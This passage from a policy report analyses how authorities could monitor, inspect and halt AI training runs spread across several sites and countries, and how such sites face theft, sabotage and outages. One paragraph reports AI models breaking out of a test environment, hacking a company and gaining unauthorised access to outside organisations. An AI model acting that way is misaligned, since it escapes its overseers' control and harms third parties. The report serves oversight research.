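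Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer couldn't realistically break the ban with one unmonitored cluster. But it could pass 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so the limit on chips enforces the ban much better than it enforces the duty to seek approval.

The definition of a cluster is also meant to cover dispersed chips. It includes chips in the same place, chips with fast connections between them, and chips "networked to perform workloads together". Under that last phrase, two distant sites that train one model count as a single cluster. A cluster also qualifies if its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, even if its speed doesn't. Counting networked sites together closes, in principle, the gap left by rules that count each building separately, but an inspector still has to discover that the sites are working together.

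Scher and colleagues set the limit so low partly because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If 350 chips were the right threshold today, it would have to be 13 in three years. Eventually authorities would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible. They therefore propose restricting research on better algorithms too, though they admit this is controversial and normally a bad idea.

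Monitoring would be expensive because many universities and ordinary companies own enough chips to exceed the limit. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed it, as would one Nvidia GB200 rack. At $2 million a year per site, as in the example above, monitoring the smallest sites would cost several times as much as their chips. The treaty would avoid part of this expense by moving chips into a limited number of monitored facilities, so a university would use its chips remotely and under supervision.

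Intrusion is a harder objection to answer. Governments would have to track who owns modest amounts of hardware, question researchers, and see code and data that companies consider their most valuable secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and control sensitive exports, and that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom much more. Only readers who already think superintelligence is likely without such a treaty will find that reply persuasive.

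Baker and colleagues, by contrast, limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical. They think excluding smaller users could help guard against government overreach, but concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

The right threshold depends on what a government wants to achieve. A government that wants to know about the largest training runs of 2026 needs to watch sites with thousands of chips, and count sites that work together as a single site. Europe's existing register could be a starting point. Preventing anyone from training even a model of DeepSeek-R1's size would require a threshold closer to the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues propose enforcing that limit by gathering the world's AI chips into fewer places.

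## Who can inspect or halt sites in several countries

An inspector who finds a suspicious training run needs a legal right to ask about it, and someone needs the power to stop it. In the European Union, both depend mainly on the AI Act, a 2024 law on AI models and the products that use them.

### Duties that follow the model

The AI Act places its duties for powerful models on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A firm that only runs a data centre and rents out chips has no duties under these rules.

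The location of the chips therefore matters very little. The Act applies to a model that a company trains in Memphis and sells in Paris, but probably not to one it trains in Finland and offers only outside the EU, even though European officials could easily visit the Finnish site.

The strictest duties depend on training compute. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks (broadly, risks from the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market), report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

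The Act counts the cumulative compute behind each model, so a run at several sites has one total:

$$C = \sum_i N_i \times P_i \times U_i \times T_i$$

Here i stands for each site in turn, whoever owns it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow an estimate of training compute based on the model's design. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If four sites each did a quarter of the training, each would perform only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the model would still be over the threshold.

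A developer can't legally avoid the Act by splitting a training run among cloud companies, but splitting it makes a false compute total harder to expose.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this duty also applies while a run is being planned, since developers reserve large amounts of compute in advance. A run on 25,000 H100s, the minimum for a medium gigafactory at its opening, would pass the threshold in about 12 days. If the two weeks began only then, the Commission might not hear of the run until day 26.

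A notification must include the estimated compute and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Act doesn't expressly require it to include the chips' location, so the Commission could learn about a large run and still have to ask which countries it was in.

### The research exemption

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Training normally happens before then, so on a broad reading of this exemption, the Commission could know about a dangerous training run and have no power over it until the model is released.

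One good argument for a narrower reading is that a duty to notify the European Commission during planning would make little sense if the law did not apply before release. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, and providers must manage systemic risks throughout that lifecycle. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

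The dispute became practical in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the Act's scope. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking believe the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

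If the Commission can act on a failure during testing, it has a better case for acting during multi-site training. Otherwise, the power to halt a training run will depend mostly on national law and contracts.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees providers of general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three increasingly severe powers. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to fix a problem or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

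Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get an AI model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can have as much access as the provider's own employees, and can make the provider turn off logs that would show what they tested. One decision addressed to the provider covers all of this, even if the model runs on machines in several countries.

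The power to inspect sites physically is separate and narrower. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets AI Office staff enter business premises, copy records, question employees and seal rooms during an inspection. This power covers AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots, when the same company or group makes both the product and the model. It also covers AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, but not models themselves.

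The premises must also belong to the "operator", which in the AI Act means the provider, the user or another business in the product's supply chain. A data centre owner that only supplies chips isn't clearly an operator. The AI Office could enter a developer's European offices while investigating its chatbot, but it would have a weaker claim to enter the rented data centre where the developer was training its next model.

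Where national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge may check that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive, but can't question whether the investigation is necessary. If a company refuses entry, national authorities must help, with police if needed. Inspecting sites in four countries could therefore involve the courts and police of all four.

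Neither regulation expressly mentions an order to stop training. In an emergency, the Commission can impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, "including" keeping a model off the market. The word "including" allows for other measures, and a lawyer could argue that pausing a training run counts as reducing risk. But the Commission would need initial evidence that the provider had broken the Act, so the dispute over research would arise again.

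### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

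OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the law. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

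That would be quick for a privacy or competition case, but it is slow for a training run. A 100-day run that began when the powers took effect would have ended on 10 November. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* also says the AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogue with companies, its "first tool of choice". Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

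### More authorities, or the mildest one?

Some people would expect oversight to improve with more host states, because each has officials who can inspect a site and refuse permission for activities there. Others expect gaps between authorities, slow coordination, and developers choosing the country with the mildest regulator.

Both can be right, depending on whether a developer needs every site or can choose among them. Suppose four countries each have a 30% chance of refusing a dangerous run, independently of one another. If the run needs all four sites, a single refusal stops it, and the chance of at least one is

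$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$$

If the run needs only one site and the developer can try them in turn, all four countries have to refuse, and the chance of that is

$$0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%$$

The authorities are equally strict in both calculations. Extra host states help oversight when each holds something the developer can't replace. Otherwise, they mostly give the developer more places to try. Many of Europe's sites could host a modest run, so for those runs the extra states seem mostly to give the developer more options. If a run needed all seven gigafactories, each site would look more like something the developer couldn't replace.

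The AI Act weakens both arguments, because the Commission alone enforces the rules on models. Under those rules, a developer gains nothing by moving to a country with a lenient regulator, and a strict host state can't add its own veto. The host state still controls building permits, grid connections and criminal investigations. It is also responsible for national security, and the AI Act doesn't apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or security purposes. If a government trained such a model on its own territory, the Commission's AI Office would have no role.

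A national authority that suspects a violation involving an AI system that the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act. The office has up to four months to say whether it will, so a 100-day training run could finish before it replies.

### What happened under the GDPR

The EU has much more experience with cross-border enforcement of its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. If a company has its main European establishment in one country, that country's regulator normally leads any case that affects people in several. Other regulators can object to its draft decision, and if they can't agree, their joint board settles the dispute. Meta's European headquarters is in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission led these cases:

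| Case | Start | Draft sent to other regulators | Result announced | Fine in the draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices | Dec 2018 | Dec 2020 | Sept 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook's use of data for advertising | May 2018 | Oct 2021 | Jan 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook's data transfers to the United States | Aug 2020 | July 2022 | May 2023 | none | €1.2 billion |

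The argument about mild regulators gets some support here, because the final fines were far above what Ireland had proposed. But it was the other countries' regulators who objected and the joint board that overruled Ireland, so the argument for having more authorities gets support as well. (Meta challenged the decisions in court.)

The cases took between 33 and 55 months. Most of that time passed before Ireland sent out its draft, and resolving the disagreements took roughly another 9 to 15 months. One slow lead regulator therefore caused more delay than the involvement of many regulators. Still, even resolving the disagreements took much longer than a 100-day training run.

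On the day the GDPR took effect, the campaign group noyb filed complaints against Facebook and Google about how they obtained users' consent. Google's Irish office didn't yet make the relevant decisions, so there was no lead regulator, and the French authority could act alone. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, less than eight months after the complaint. The Facebook complaint took more than four and a half years. The cases differed in other ways, but the difference in procedure probably explains a good part of the gap.

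Italy acted even faster in 2023, when OpenAI had no establishment in the EU. At the end of March, its regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and the company blocked Italian users. The service returned about four weeks later with changes to its privacy settings. Supporters of having many authorities hope for cases like this, in which one authority forces a powerful company to respond while others are still considering what to do. But the order didn't affect the machines or OpenAI's training of new models.

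Christoph argues that the AI Act avoids the GDPR's fragmented enforcement because the Commission itself fines model providers. This prevents a lenient lead regulator from holding up enforcement, but it also means that no national regulator can serve as a backup. Italy, for example, couldn't step in under the Act's rules on models if the AI Office were too slow. The office is also small for its task. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the staff supervising general-purpose models should grow to at least 160 by 2030.

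Privacy cases also mostly concern conduct that continues for years, so a late decision can still change it, whereas a late decision about a training run comes after the model exists. A company can't easily move its headquarters to get a milder regulator, but a customer can sometimes move a computing job to another country within hours.

### Halting a run on day 60

Suppose a run should take 100 days and that an authority wants to stop it on day 60, with 40 days of work left. If one site with a share s of the computing power shuts down and the others carry on, the remaining time becomes

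$$T' = \frac{40}{1-s}$$

This assumes that speed is proportional to the number of chips. It also assumes data parallelism, so each remaining site still has the whole model and can continue from the last exchange of updates. The federated gigafactory has 25,000 chips at its main site and 5,000 at each of three others, the same illustrative sizes as in the earlier funding example for AI Gigafactory Northern.

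| Arrangement | Who could stop the whole run | One host state acts alone and shuts | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, three equal sites | The owner | One site | 60 |
| Federated gigafactory in four countries | The developer, or the consortium | A small site | 46 |
| The same gigafactory | The developer, or the consortium | The main site | 107 |
| Volunteer network with no coordinator | Nobody | A tenth of the machines | 44 |

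No state stops the run by itself in any of these cases. Closing the gigafactory's main site has the largest effect. It more than doubles the run's remaining time and gives other authorities about three and a half months to join in.

Linked sites with one owner are the easiest to halt, even when they are far apart. The owner controls the program that coordinates the run, so a valid order to its head office can stop every site within minutes. If the owner is American, a US court or agency can probably enforce an order against it more directly than a European one can. The European Commission can threaten fines and keep the model off the EU market, but a company that sells nothing in Europe has less reason to obey than one with many customers there.

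A host state acting alone might have more success halting a training run if the coordinating program, such as the one in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, runs on its territory. Shutting down that program would interrupt the exchange of updates, but a careful developer would keep a spare copy in another country. A developer who had divided the model itself among the sites would be more vulnerable, since losing any site would remove part of the model. The run would then have to pause until the developer restored that part from a copy saved elsewhere.

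Nokia and its partners plan to divide the work of running a federated gigafactory with sites in four countries. A model's developer may be a customer that owns none of the equipment. If the developer disobeyed an order, the authority could turn to the consortium, which could cancel the customer's access at all four sites. The tender rules require the consortium to have common management. But the AI Act gives the Commission no clear power to order the cancellation, because the consortium isn't the provider of the customer's model.

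Each of the four governments could act under its own laws, but it would need legal grounds, and courts in the four countries might rule differently. Cutting the network wouldn't reliably stop the run either, because if the sites exchange updates only occasionally, each could continue alone for a while and send its results once reconnected. The simplest solution would be for the four states to agree, before the site opens, that a halt order from any one of them binds the consortium everywhere.

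If a network has no coordinator, an order would have to reach every contributor separately. Kryś and colleagues explain that in a true peer-to-peer network, the machines check one another's work with cryptographic proofs, and machines that replace failed ones get their instructions from their peers. It may also be unclear who the provider is, at least until someone puts the finished model on the market.

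Existing volunteer runs are easier to stop, because most still have a central server or an organiser that officials can approach.

Stopping the training also leaves the existing model intact. In the two data-parallel examples, each site has a copy of the weights that may already be useful on day 60. Running a model for many users takes a lot of specialised hardware, so Kryś and colleagues think intervention is still possible even after a developer publishes the weights. They warn that this option would also disappear if volunteers learned to run large models across a network, as some startups are trying to do.

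### Conditions in EuroHPC's contracts

The EU and participating states will buy computing time from the gigafactories, and as buyers they could use the contract to fill some of the gaps in the AI Act. A consortium could agree to identify its largest customers, let inspectors see its workload records, and suspend a customer when an agreed authority tells it to. It could put the same terms in its contracts with those customers. Because the consortium would have consented in advance, an inspection would be much less likely to need a court's permission.

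This would work across borders, since one contract can cover a consortium's sites in four countries. It could also apply during a model's training, when the AI Act's research exemption causes the most problems.

The main difficulty is public buyers' limited bargaining power. The EU would pay up to €100 million for a medium gigafactory's first phase. If the states matched that, public purchases would total €200 million over five years, or €40 million a year. A private customer renting all 25,000 chips for 100 days at €2 per chip-hour would pay the consortium €120 million, three times a year's public purchases. A consortium that risked losing only its public contract might keep the private customer. Larger penalties or a right to take control of the site would be a stronger deterrent, but they might also put off bidders.

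Open Future found that, under the tender's terms, global cloud companies may act as anchor customers and keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they rent and the services they sell to their own users. Those services may also fall outside the conditions meant to keep the gigafactory under European control.

If EuroHPC accepts such an arrangement, it could buy computing time at a site yet know little about how a large part of that site is used. It would be one step further removed from the cloud company's customers than from the consortium's. EuroHPC could allow this autonomy but require the cloud company to report any customer using more than a certain amount of compute.

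### Dependence on American suppliers

Nearly all of the scattered European sites depend on chips from two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, so the United States can influence sites in many countries at once.

Export rules are the strongest form of that influence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let companies sell advanced AI chips to ten EU countries with few restrictions and capped sales to the other seventeen. Finland and Sweden were among the ten, but Estonia and Latvia were not, so the rule would have divided the four countries in Nokia's bid. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

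An export rule can prevent a site from opening or growing, but it can't switch off chips that have already arrived. A site that lost access to spare parts and software updates would decline over months or years. Export rules can therefore help limit who can train a frontier model in the future, but they are nearly useless for stopping a training run already in its 60th day.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American investigators with a warrant or another suitable legal order can make an American cloud company hand over data it controls, wherever it stores the data, including in Europe. If such a company rented part of a gigafactory, American officials investigating a crime might be able to get records there that the host state had never seen. It would be much harder for them to get records from a European operator with no American business. The act lets investigators obtain evidence but gives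 nobody a general power to stop computation.

This dependence makes scattered sites easier to control as a group, but a foreign government with its own priorities holds that control. The US government might use it to stop a dangerous run, to protect American companies or to win a trade dispute, and the 2025 rule shows how quickly US policy can change. European authorities can't build an oversight system that relies on US help, though they can ask for it.

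### Who owns the sites

The ability to halt a training run quickly helps oversight, but it can also be misused. Whoever can stop any training run can stop a competitor's, or one by researchers whose work embarrasses the government. A company or state that controls most of the world's compute could train a powerful model in secret and refuse chips to anyone who might build a rival model.

Spreading ownership of chips among many independent bodies is one possible safeguard, because anyone trying to monopolise them would have to persuade, buy or coerce many of the owners. Kryś and colleagues count this among the benefits of decentralised AI. They suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could help people and countries keep economic and political power, but they take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall.

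Dividing compute among several countries restrains governments as well as companies. A government that seizes a gigafactory in its own territory gets a small share of Europe's compute, whereas one that seizes the world's only large site gets all the compute there. The division also slows down a government with good reasons to intervene. People who mainly fear reckless developers will want one authority that can act within hours, while those who mainly fear abuse of power will accept some delay. Review by independent courts helps with both fears, as long as the authority can act first in an emergency and justify itself afterwards.

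Spreading the sites does none of this if they all belong to the same owner. Microsoft's linked data centres are hundreds of miles apart, but one board of directors controls them. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of the owners' shares, and dividing 1 by the total gives an effective number of owners:

$$n = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The effective number of bodies in control, n, would be 6.6 if seven independent consortia each owned one of the seven gigafactories at their minimum opening sizes. If one owner held the same seven sites, n would be 1. If the consortia stayed independent but one cloud company rented half of every site and controlled what ran there, n would be about 3.5.

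## Theft, sabotage and outages at one site or many

Independent owners can stop one company or government from controlling all the compute, but each owner has to keep intruders out. Thieves could copy a model's weights, saboteurs could ruin a training run, and a fire, a power cut or a missile could put a whole site out of action.

More sites make theft more likely, because a thief needs only one complete copy of the weights, but a single event is less likely to shut down every site. Spreading out can raise or lower the risk from sabotage, depending on whether the saboteur corrupts the model or destroys equipment.

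Theft of a model's weights matters for oversight because inspections and lawful halt orders work only on sites and developers that an authority can reach. A thief can run the model on other chips, possibly in a country where nobody will intervene.

### How the risk of theft grows with the number of sites

Suppose that n sites each hold a complete copy of the weights, and that intruders have a chance q of breaching any given site in a year. A site escapes with probability 1 − q. If breaches are independent, all n sites escape with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one breach is

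$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

No reliable public figure for q exists, so this illustration assumes 2%. The yearly risk is then 2% for one site, 13% for seven and 32% for nineteen.

These results assume that every site holds the weights all year, behind equally good security. Other assumptions give very different ones:

| Assumption | 1 site | 7 sites | 19 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site holds the weights all year | 2% | 13% | 32% |
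| Every site holds them for a 100-day run, then deletes them | 0.6% | 4% | 10% |
| One site holds them, but shares logins with the others | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Every site holds them, and the sites divide a fixed security budget | 2% | 65% | almost 100% |

The risk of theft depends on how many sites hold the weights. The AI Factories work separately, so a model trained at one of them doesn't have to be copied to the other eighteen, and the risk stays at 2%. Data-parallel training across sites puts a full copy at every participating site. But a company with many customers also has to copy a finished model to each data centre that serves them. The training sites may therefore account for a small part of the total risk, which weakens theft as an argument against multi-site training in particular.

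Keeping the weights at one site protects them less if sites share logins. In the table, intruders who breach any other site have an assumed 25% chance of finding a login there that opens the site with the weights. With nineteen sites, that raises the risk of theft from 2% to 10%.

The table's figures for the divided budget are based on the assumption that halving a site's security spending doubles its chance of a breach, q. Each of the seven sites gets a seventh of the money, so q rises to 14%. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because one team can secure the software for all seven sites, although each site still needs its own guards, cameras and vetted staff.

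Breaches may not be independent, because the sites may run the same software. If one flaw opened either all seven sites or none, the yearly chance of a theft would be 2% instead of 13%. Seven identical copies are worth no more to a thief than one, but a saboteur could use the same flaw to stop all seven sites at once.

One weak site can also account for most of the risk. If six sites each have a 1% chance of a breach and a seventh has a 20% chance, the chance of a breach at one or more sites is 25%. Eliminating the risk at the six good sites would lower that only to 20%, while cutting the seventh site's risk to 1% would lower it to 7%.

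Adding sites can instead lower the risk of theft if the developer divides the model so that no site has all of it. If four sites each held a different quarter, a thief would have to breach all four, with a chance of 0.02⁴, or about one in six million. The volunteers who trained Pluralis-8B divided the model in roughly this way. This approach requires much more traffic between sites, and any backup that stores the whole model becomes the obvious target.

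### The intrusions of May 2020

In May 2020 intruders moved between academic supercomputing centres in several European countries using the logins of researchers who had accounts at more than one centre. Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, describes the attack in *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers* (2026).

Researchers often start on a small university machine and collect accounts on larger ones. Many log in with an SSH key pair, which consists of a public file on the supercomputer and a private file on the machine they log in from. A passphrase should protect the private file, but the software lets users leave it blank, and the supercomputer's administrator can't tell whether they have. Another file on the same machine lists the systems the user has logged in to, so an intruder there could find both a working key and a list of places to try it.

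The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, near Munich, traced its own intrusion to keys with blank passphrases on outside systems and to a software flaw that gave ordinary users administrator powers, according to Duo's *Stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks*. Davenport writes that people without access to classified information still don't know what the intruders exploited.

RWTH Aachen IT Center's *Protecting the HPC account with MFA* (2023) reports that just under a dozen European supercomputers went offline, including machines at Jülich and Stuttgart. Both sites now host AI Factories. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* lists five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg alone. In Britain, the intruders probably came in through ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) adds centres in Switzerland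 and possibly Spain.

Some operators shut down as a precaution. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record that Isambard, a regional British machine, went offline although its staff had found no evidence that intruders had accessed it. On 20 May, EGI (2020), a federation of research data centres, also had no evidence that the intruders had reached its members. So the shared keys spread the intrusion widely, but not to every connected centre.

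Recovery times varied even more. ARCHER was back after ten days and Bath's machine after nine. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology needed about a month (KIT, 2020). The University of Duisburg-Essen's supercomputer returned in September, and then only with restrictions, according to the university's *IT security* leaflet. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* describes the outages as lasting hours or perhaps days, which is far shorter than the outages at these centres.

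Nobody has publicly established what the intruders wanted. EGI's security team believed that the aim was to mine cryptocurrency, and described the attacker as "hopping from one victim to another" in a statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) reported that the University of Edinburgh called the mining explanation incorrect in its own case, and Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage. The Leibniz centre found no sign that anyone had read or changed users' data. The team at Bath had no evidence either way on whether the intruders had taken anything. If the machine had held the weights of a powerful model, its owner might never have known whether the intruders had taken a copy.

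Warnings did not spread well between sites. Jülich's warning reached Edinburgh through the German and British branches of Cray, the company that built ARCHER. Davenport complains that Britain's larger centres kept information to themselves. At Bath, the first alert arrived late on a Monday night with an uninformative subject line, and a filter later marked the response team's emails as spam.

### One login for many machines

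Centres tightened their logins afterwards, though at different speeds. ARCHER began to require a password as well as a key with a passphrase. Karlsruhe banned keys at first, which broke researchers' automated jobs. By August 2020 it allowed them again with a one-time code, which automated jobs didn't need if their key could run only a single approved command. In May 2020 British staff were still discussing whether a second login step would be overkill, although many American centres already used one. Aachen, which the intruders hadn't reached, was still testing a second step in January 2023.

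EuroHPC's common portal now gives users one login for several of its supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (April 2026). The portal uses SSH certificates, according to LUMI. A central service can set these to expire, so a stolen one may soon be useless. Users also have to prove their identity with a passport, according to *EFP Account* by IT4Innovations, a Czech centre. This also helps oversight, because one person can't easily pose as several customers.

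A breach of the shared login service could give an attacker access to every site. Suppose the service halves each site's own yearly risk of a breach, from 2% to 1%, but has a 3% yearly risk of being breached itself. For seven sites that hold the weights, the chance of at least one breach falls from 13% to about 10%. For one site, it would rise from 2% to 4%. A shared login can therefore be worthwhile for a scattered network, but in this example it adds a 3% yearly chance of losing control of all seven sites together.

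### Standards for protecting weights

Current standards owe a great deal to *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. They described 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
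| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was out of reach at the time, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. They also advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, which is a reason to concentrate the copies but not necessarily the chips.

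When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held its weights. This slows theft because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a thief who could send out only 10 megabits per second would need more than 18 days to steal it all.

Multi-site training needs an exception to such a limit. The 160-gigabit-per-second link that would suit low-communication training of the same model could carry all the weights in 100 seconds. A developer can keep most of the protection by encrypting the link and allowing it to connect only to the other training sites, but a large transfer on that link would no longer look suspicious.

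Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models should keep a secure register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. Spreading a training run over seven sites makes that register longer but not much harder to keep.

Those measures bind the developer, while EuroHPC JU's tender sets requirements for the operator of a gigafactory. A consortium needs certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a dated plan to get it. The certificate shows that an organisation has a sound process for handling risks, whereas RAND's levels describe which attackers a system could withstand.

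The tender also calls for compliance with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important services, and for a plan to replace encryption that quantum computers could break. Evaluators look for isolated zones for sensitive work, including some with no outside network connection. Consortia can't subcontract core technical operations to companies based outside the EU. They must screen all users, including the customers of any cloud company that rents part of the site. Screening narrows one of the gaps in monitoring gigafactories, though it doesn't show what a customer later runs.

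Security counts for little in the scoring of bids. It shares a criterion with the quality of user support, and that criterion is worth 15 of the 100 technical points. The technical score makes up 40% of the first part of the evaluation, so security and user support together account for at most 6% of that part. A bid fails if it gets fewer than 9 of the 15 points, but good user support could make up for mediocre security.

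A more serious weakness in the rules for multi-country gigafactories is that EuroHPC gives the whole project one score for each criterion and separately assesses technical quality only at the full-size sites. In a project with one large site and three small ones, a poorly protected small site might barely affect the score. If a developer trained a model across all four, that site would hold a complete copy of the weights. EuroHPC could fix this by setting a minimum security level for every site that stores weights.

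### Losing one site of seven

Outages follow different arithmetic. Suppose every site has a 5% chance each year of a long outage. On average, the owner then loses 5% of its capacity to outages whether it has one site or seven equal ones, but the losses come in different forms:

| | One site | Seven equal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one site | 5% | 30% |
| Share of capacity lost with each site | 100% | 14% |
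| Chance of losing everything | 5% | less than one in a billion |

If a training run stops when any site fails, spreading it over seven sites raises the chance of an interruption from 5% to 30%. If the other sites can carry on, as in Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, losing one of the seven with 60 days of work left adds only 10 days. Dispersal therefore makes a run more resilient only if the software tolerates the loss of a site.

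The damage from an outage also depends on backups. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline. The government had other data centres, but it had no outside backup of an online drive that civil servants used, and the fire destroyed about 858 terabytes of their files. A developer with a single site can avoid such a loss by storing a copy of the weights elsewhere. If the site failed, though, the developer would still have no chips to continue the training run, and the copy would give thieves a second target. If each location had a 2% yearly risk of theft, the second copy would raise the total risk to about 4%.

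Outages can also start far from a site. EuroHPC JU expects gigafactories to have enough backup power for 48 to 72 hours, three separate fibre routes and duplicate network equipment. In September 2025 arsonists, who an anonymous letter said were targeting a technology park, cut the power to about 50,000 customers in south-east Berlin for up to two and a half days, which is within the range EuroHPC asks backup power to cover. Another arson attack, in January 2026, left parts of south-west Berlin without electricity for more than four days. A gigafactory there would have run out of backup power unless it could get more fuel. Sites in seven countries would be unlikely to lose power at the same time.

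### Sabotage from inside a run

A saboteur who corrupts the model can do more damage than one who breaks machines. With data parallelism, bad updates from one site change the weights at every site. The chance that a saboteur gets into at least one site follows the same formula as for theft and grows with the number of sites.

The damage may be obvious, as when a few wrong bits ruined the run in Reddy's small test. A careful saboteur would aim for less visible damage, such as a flaw that appears only in certain situations. Restarting from a saved copy helps only if the developer notices the problem and knows when it began.

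The developer can compare the sites' updates and reject any that look wrong. Covenant-72B's organisers needed a check like this because strangers were contributing to the model. A company that trusts its own sites may skip the check, although an intruder at one of them would be just as dangerous. If independent sites train separate models, corrupt updates at one can't reach the others.

### Drone strikes on data centres

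On 1 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Soon afterwards, a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes this as possibly the first time anyone had targeted such facilities in a war. The attacks disrupted banking, payments, food delivery and other services. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

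Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that data centres have physical locations that drones can hit. The strikes also showed that using several sites close together gives limited protection. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres kept far enough apart to survive an ordinary accident. Moho Amer (2026), in *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain*, reported serious disruption in two of the three zones in the Emirates, whereas a fire would probably have affected only one. A month later, Di Pasquali (2026) reported further trouble in Bahrain in *AWS Bahrain region "disrupted" by drone activity*.

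The outage table treats each site's failure as independent, which is reasonable for fires but not for war, because an attacker that can reach one site can often reach its neighbours, even across a border. Seven European sites would be much farther apart than Amazon's zones, but a state with enough long-range missiles could still reach all of them. Long-range drones can cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while a gigafactory costs billions of euros, so having to hit seven targets instead of one might not deter a government already at war.

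Compute is easier to defend from air attack when it is concentrated at one site, because a government can afford strong defences there. Seven sites in seven countries need seven sets of defences, and some sites may have none.

### Threatening a rival's data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats the vulnerability of data centres as a possible source of stability. A state that controlled a superintelligence might be able to dominate all others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals would act before this happened. They would spy on the project, then use cyberattacks to damage its training runs and, if necessary, physically attack its data centres. A government that expected this response would have little reason to start a race for superintelligence.

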